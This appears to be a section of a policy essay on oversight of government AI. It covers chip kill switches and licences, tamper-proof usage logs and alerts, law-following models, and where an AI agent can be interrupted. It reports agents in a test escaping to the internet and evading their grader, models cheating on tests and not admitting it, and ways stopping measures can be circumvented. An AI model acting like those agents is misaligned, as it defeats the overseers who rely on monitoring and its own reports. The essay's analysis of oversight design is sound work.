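The design mainly guards against a secret private group with perhaps $1 billion to spend. Petrie treats a state that physically holds the chips as a harder case, and this case includes a government trying to escape limits on its own AI. Such a government could also order a domestic manufacturer to leave the blocks out. Ansari argues that such hardware should aim to reveal tampering, since no chip can be completely secure. That would deter a government that feared exposure, provided that inspectors could examine the chips.

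A licence that controls new chips does not stop an agency from running a copy of the model on older ones. The supplier could respond by encrypting the weights so that only a protected area of a licensed chip can read them. But according to Ansari, the protection on the H100 did not yet extend across several chips working together. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways round similar protections on Intel's processors. The supplier would have to encrypt the weights before delivery, and encryption does not restrict models whose weights are already public.

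Kill switches also face political opposition. Nvidia opposes them, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* links its position to foreign customers' distrust. Many countries would reasonably hesitate to buy chips that a foreign authority could turn off. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, would require companies to verify where their chips are. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, stresses that its text expressly does not require a kill switch. In July 2026 the bill was likely to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office.

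*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) assumes that a trusted authority would control licence renewal. Much of the proposal depends on this assumption because, as Perez points out, the effectiveness of a renewable licence depends on who decides whether to renew it and what evidence that person sees.

### Usage records and automatic alerts

Forethought wants agencies to log their use of AI comprehensively and to treat the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity to an outside body, such as the surveillance court or a congressional committee. Forethought also wants GAO to have more capacity to audit national security AI, and whistleblowers to have more freedom to talk to Congress.

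AI systems can be easier to audit than people because they often write out their reasoning and automatically record what they do. In 2009 the surveillance court had to rely on the NSA's description of its searches, whereas a complete log would contain the searches themselves. But someone has to keep the log, and government contracts often require the supplier to retain no data, so the supplier may have nothing to show an investigator.

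The log also has to be kept where neither the agency nor the AI can tamper with it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test broke out to the internet and tried to evade the software grading them. Perez recommends keeping essential records where an agent cannot change or delete them. A custodian could hold a second copy, or at least a digital fingerprint of each entry that would expose later changes.

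False alarms could overwhelm whoever receives the alerts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agency uses AI a million times a day and ten of those uses are improper. Monitoring software catches nine of the ten but also flags one proper use in every thousand. The outside body receives about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine are real. A committee with a few cleared staff could not investigate them all, so it would have to add a second stage of automatic checks or examine a random sample.

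Intelligence agencies would object that an alert could expose an operation or a source. A central record of everything an agency asks its AI would also be valuable to a foreign spy. The scholars writing in Lawfare ask whether another AI system could audit the agency's without revealing sensitive information. For example, an auditor inside the classified network might report only that someone had searched for 40 journalists without recording a legal authority. Cleared staff could then ask to see more. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a classified network, but the Dutch CTIVD's direct access to secret systems suggests that secrecy alone is a weak reason to exclude outsiders.

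An alert also needs to reach someone who can act on it. Laws in California and New York require AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but according to Perez, neither law specifies what the office should do next. Alerts about government AI would be more useful if they went to the custodians who decide on renewal, or to a judge who could order a stop. The scholars in Lawfare also ask whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically, so that judges would not have to depend on the agency to carry them out.

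### Models that refuse unlawful orders

The AI itself could also refuse. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that as AI agents become more capable, they will be able to do more things that would be illegal if a person did them. They propose designing agents to obey the law, even when breaking it would serve the person giving the instructions. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an evaluation of the proposal, explains that the proposal draws on the law governing people who act on behalf of others. An employee, for example, has an independent duty to obey the law, which prevents an employer from profiting by having someone else break it.

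*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) proposes that the government verify that AI agents will refuse illegal orders before entrusting them with its powers. A model that refuses needs no custodian or network connection, so this safeguard could work even in an isolated deployment that the supplier cannot monitor. It would also restore some of the resistance that a government loses when it replaces its staff with AI.

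The hard part is deciding what counts as unlawful. Suppose an agency tells a model to identify everyone who attended a protest. The agency's lawyers say this is legal, and no court has ruled on it. If the model follows the lawyers' opinion, the agency is judging the legality of its own request. If the model relies on its own reading of the law, the company that trained it has a large influence on the answer. Waiting for a judge to rule would make the model useless for anything urgent.

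The June 2026 memorandum on national security AI calls for systems that are "steerable, and controllable" and that operate lawfully, as quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). These requirements conflict when the person steering the system gives an illegal order.

A narrower rule would be easier to apply. Forethought suggests that, at a minimum, government AI should not help anyone undermine the constitutional order. Forethought's 2025 report adds that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or require approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judicial veto. Such rules might stop a model from helping to arrest legislators, but they would not settle most disputes about surveillance.

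Training a model to refuse also shifts power to its developer, which was much of the Department of War's complaint about Anthropic. A company could build its own politics into an army's systems, or an executive could secretly make them loyal to the company. Forethought recommends published rules for how models behave, independent tests for hidden loyalties, and buying military AI from several developers. A legislature could also write the most important rules for the company to implement. These measures would reduce the developer's discretion, but its engineers would still have to decide how general rules apply in thousands of situations.

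A mistaken refusal usually does less damage than a shutdown because the model declines one task and continues with the rest. An officer who believes the order is lawful can still carry it out without AI, unless the agency no longer has anyone who can do the work. An enemy might also exploit fixed limits, for instance by painting medical symbols on a missile launcher so that an automated weapon holds its fire. Enemies can try the same trick on human soldiers, but an enemy who found a weakness in one copy of a model could use it against every copy.

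A government that holds the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing. AI companies already give some of their own staff versions with few safeguards. It is also hard to verify that a model will refuse illegal orders in use, because it might behave differently than it did in testing. Perez cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every leading model tried to cheat and none reliably admitted it.

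Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. It still argues that some would-be usurpers would act only if they had an easy chance, and that a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. The first point is plausible, but the second looks weaker now that the Department of War has excluded Anthropic for keeping its terms.

### Stopping powers in existing AI law

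Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements for stopping an AI system. None of the seven fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop, what records they must preserve or when the system may restart. Only three of the seven are aimed at systems already in operation: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese law.

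The EU Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but no public authority may press it. An organisation using such a system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. A police force that uses one therefore makes that judgment itself, even though it benefits from the system. Regulators can order a recall, though generally only after the company or user has failed to fix the problem.

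Vietnam's law divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must respond, and a government agency can require them to suspend the system. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to someone's life or body. The agency head can also make this demand of another government agency, which must comply unless it has good cause not to. But both agencies belong to the same executive, and the law does not specify which should lead in an emergency.

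A US bill from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Congress has not passed it. The Secretary also oversees ICE, so the bill would not create an independent check on that agency's facial recognition.

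### Stopping powers at several points

Perez argues that no single switch can stop an AI agent, because its parts often run on machines belonging to different organisations. He identifies six places where someone could interrupt the agent.

| Where to interrupt | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | Other systems may carry out instructions it has already issued |
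| Connections to tools and services | The organisation using the agent | The agent may find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | The user or a cloud company | Someone can restart the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The program continues with requests already under way |
| The chips | A chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover buying chips, not using them |
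| The electricity supply | A utility or data centre | The cut may destroy the logs |

Stopping an agent everywhere does not recall messages it has already sent or reverse payments it has already made. Perez therefore wants some actions to take effect only after a delay. For example, a transfer would be held before it settles.

Under his proposal, the law would require whoever controls each point to maintain a way to stop the agent and to use it when ordered. They would agree on a plan before deployment. In an emergency, the responsible agency could order cloud companies and others to interrupt a specified activity. The agency would give reasons for each order and set conditions for restarting, and the order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still necessary. Anyone affected could get a prompt review. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able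 to provide a minimum service without the AI.

The duty to cooperate matters because volunteers can stop cooperating. When the Conficker computer worm spread in 2008, security companies and internet registries worked together to contain it, but one participant recalled that nobody could force the others to act. Adding points where a system can be stopped also gives impostors more ways to shut it down, so Perez wants every command to be authenticated by a mechanism the agent cannot influence.

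Perez designed this mainly for dangerous systems that companies build and run, where a public agency is the natural outsider to give the order. When the government is the user, someone else has to give it, such as a court. Different organizations also have to control the points. A police force that uses a commercial agent may depend on three or four companies, and a judge could order any of them to stop. On a classified network, the agency may control the program, the servers, the chips and the backup generator, so a judge could order only the agency itself to stop.
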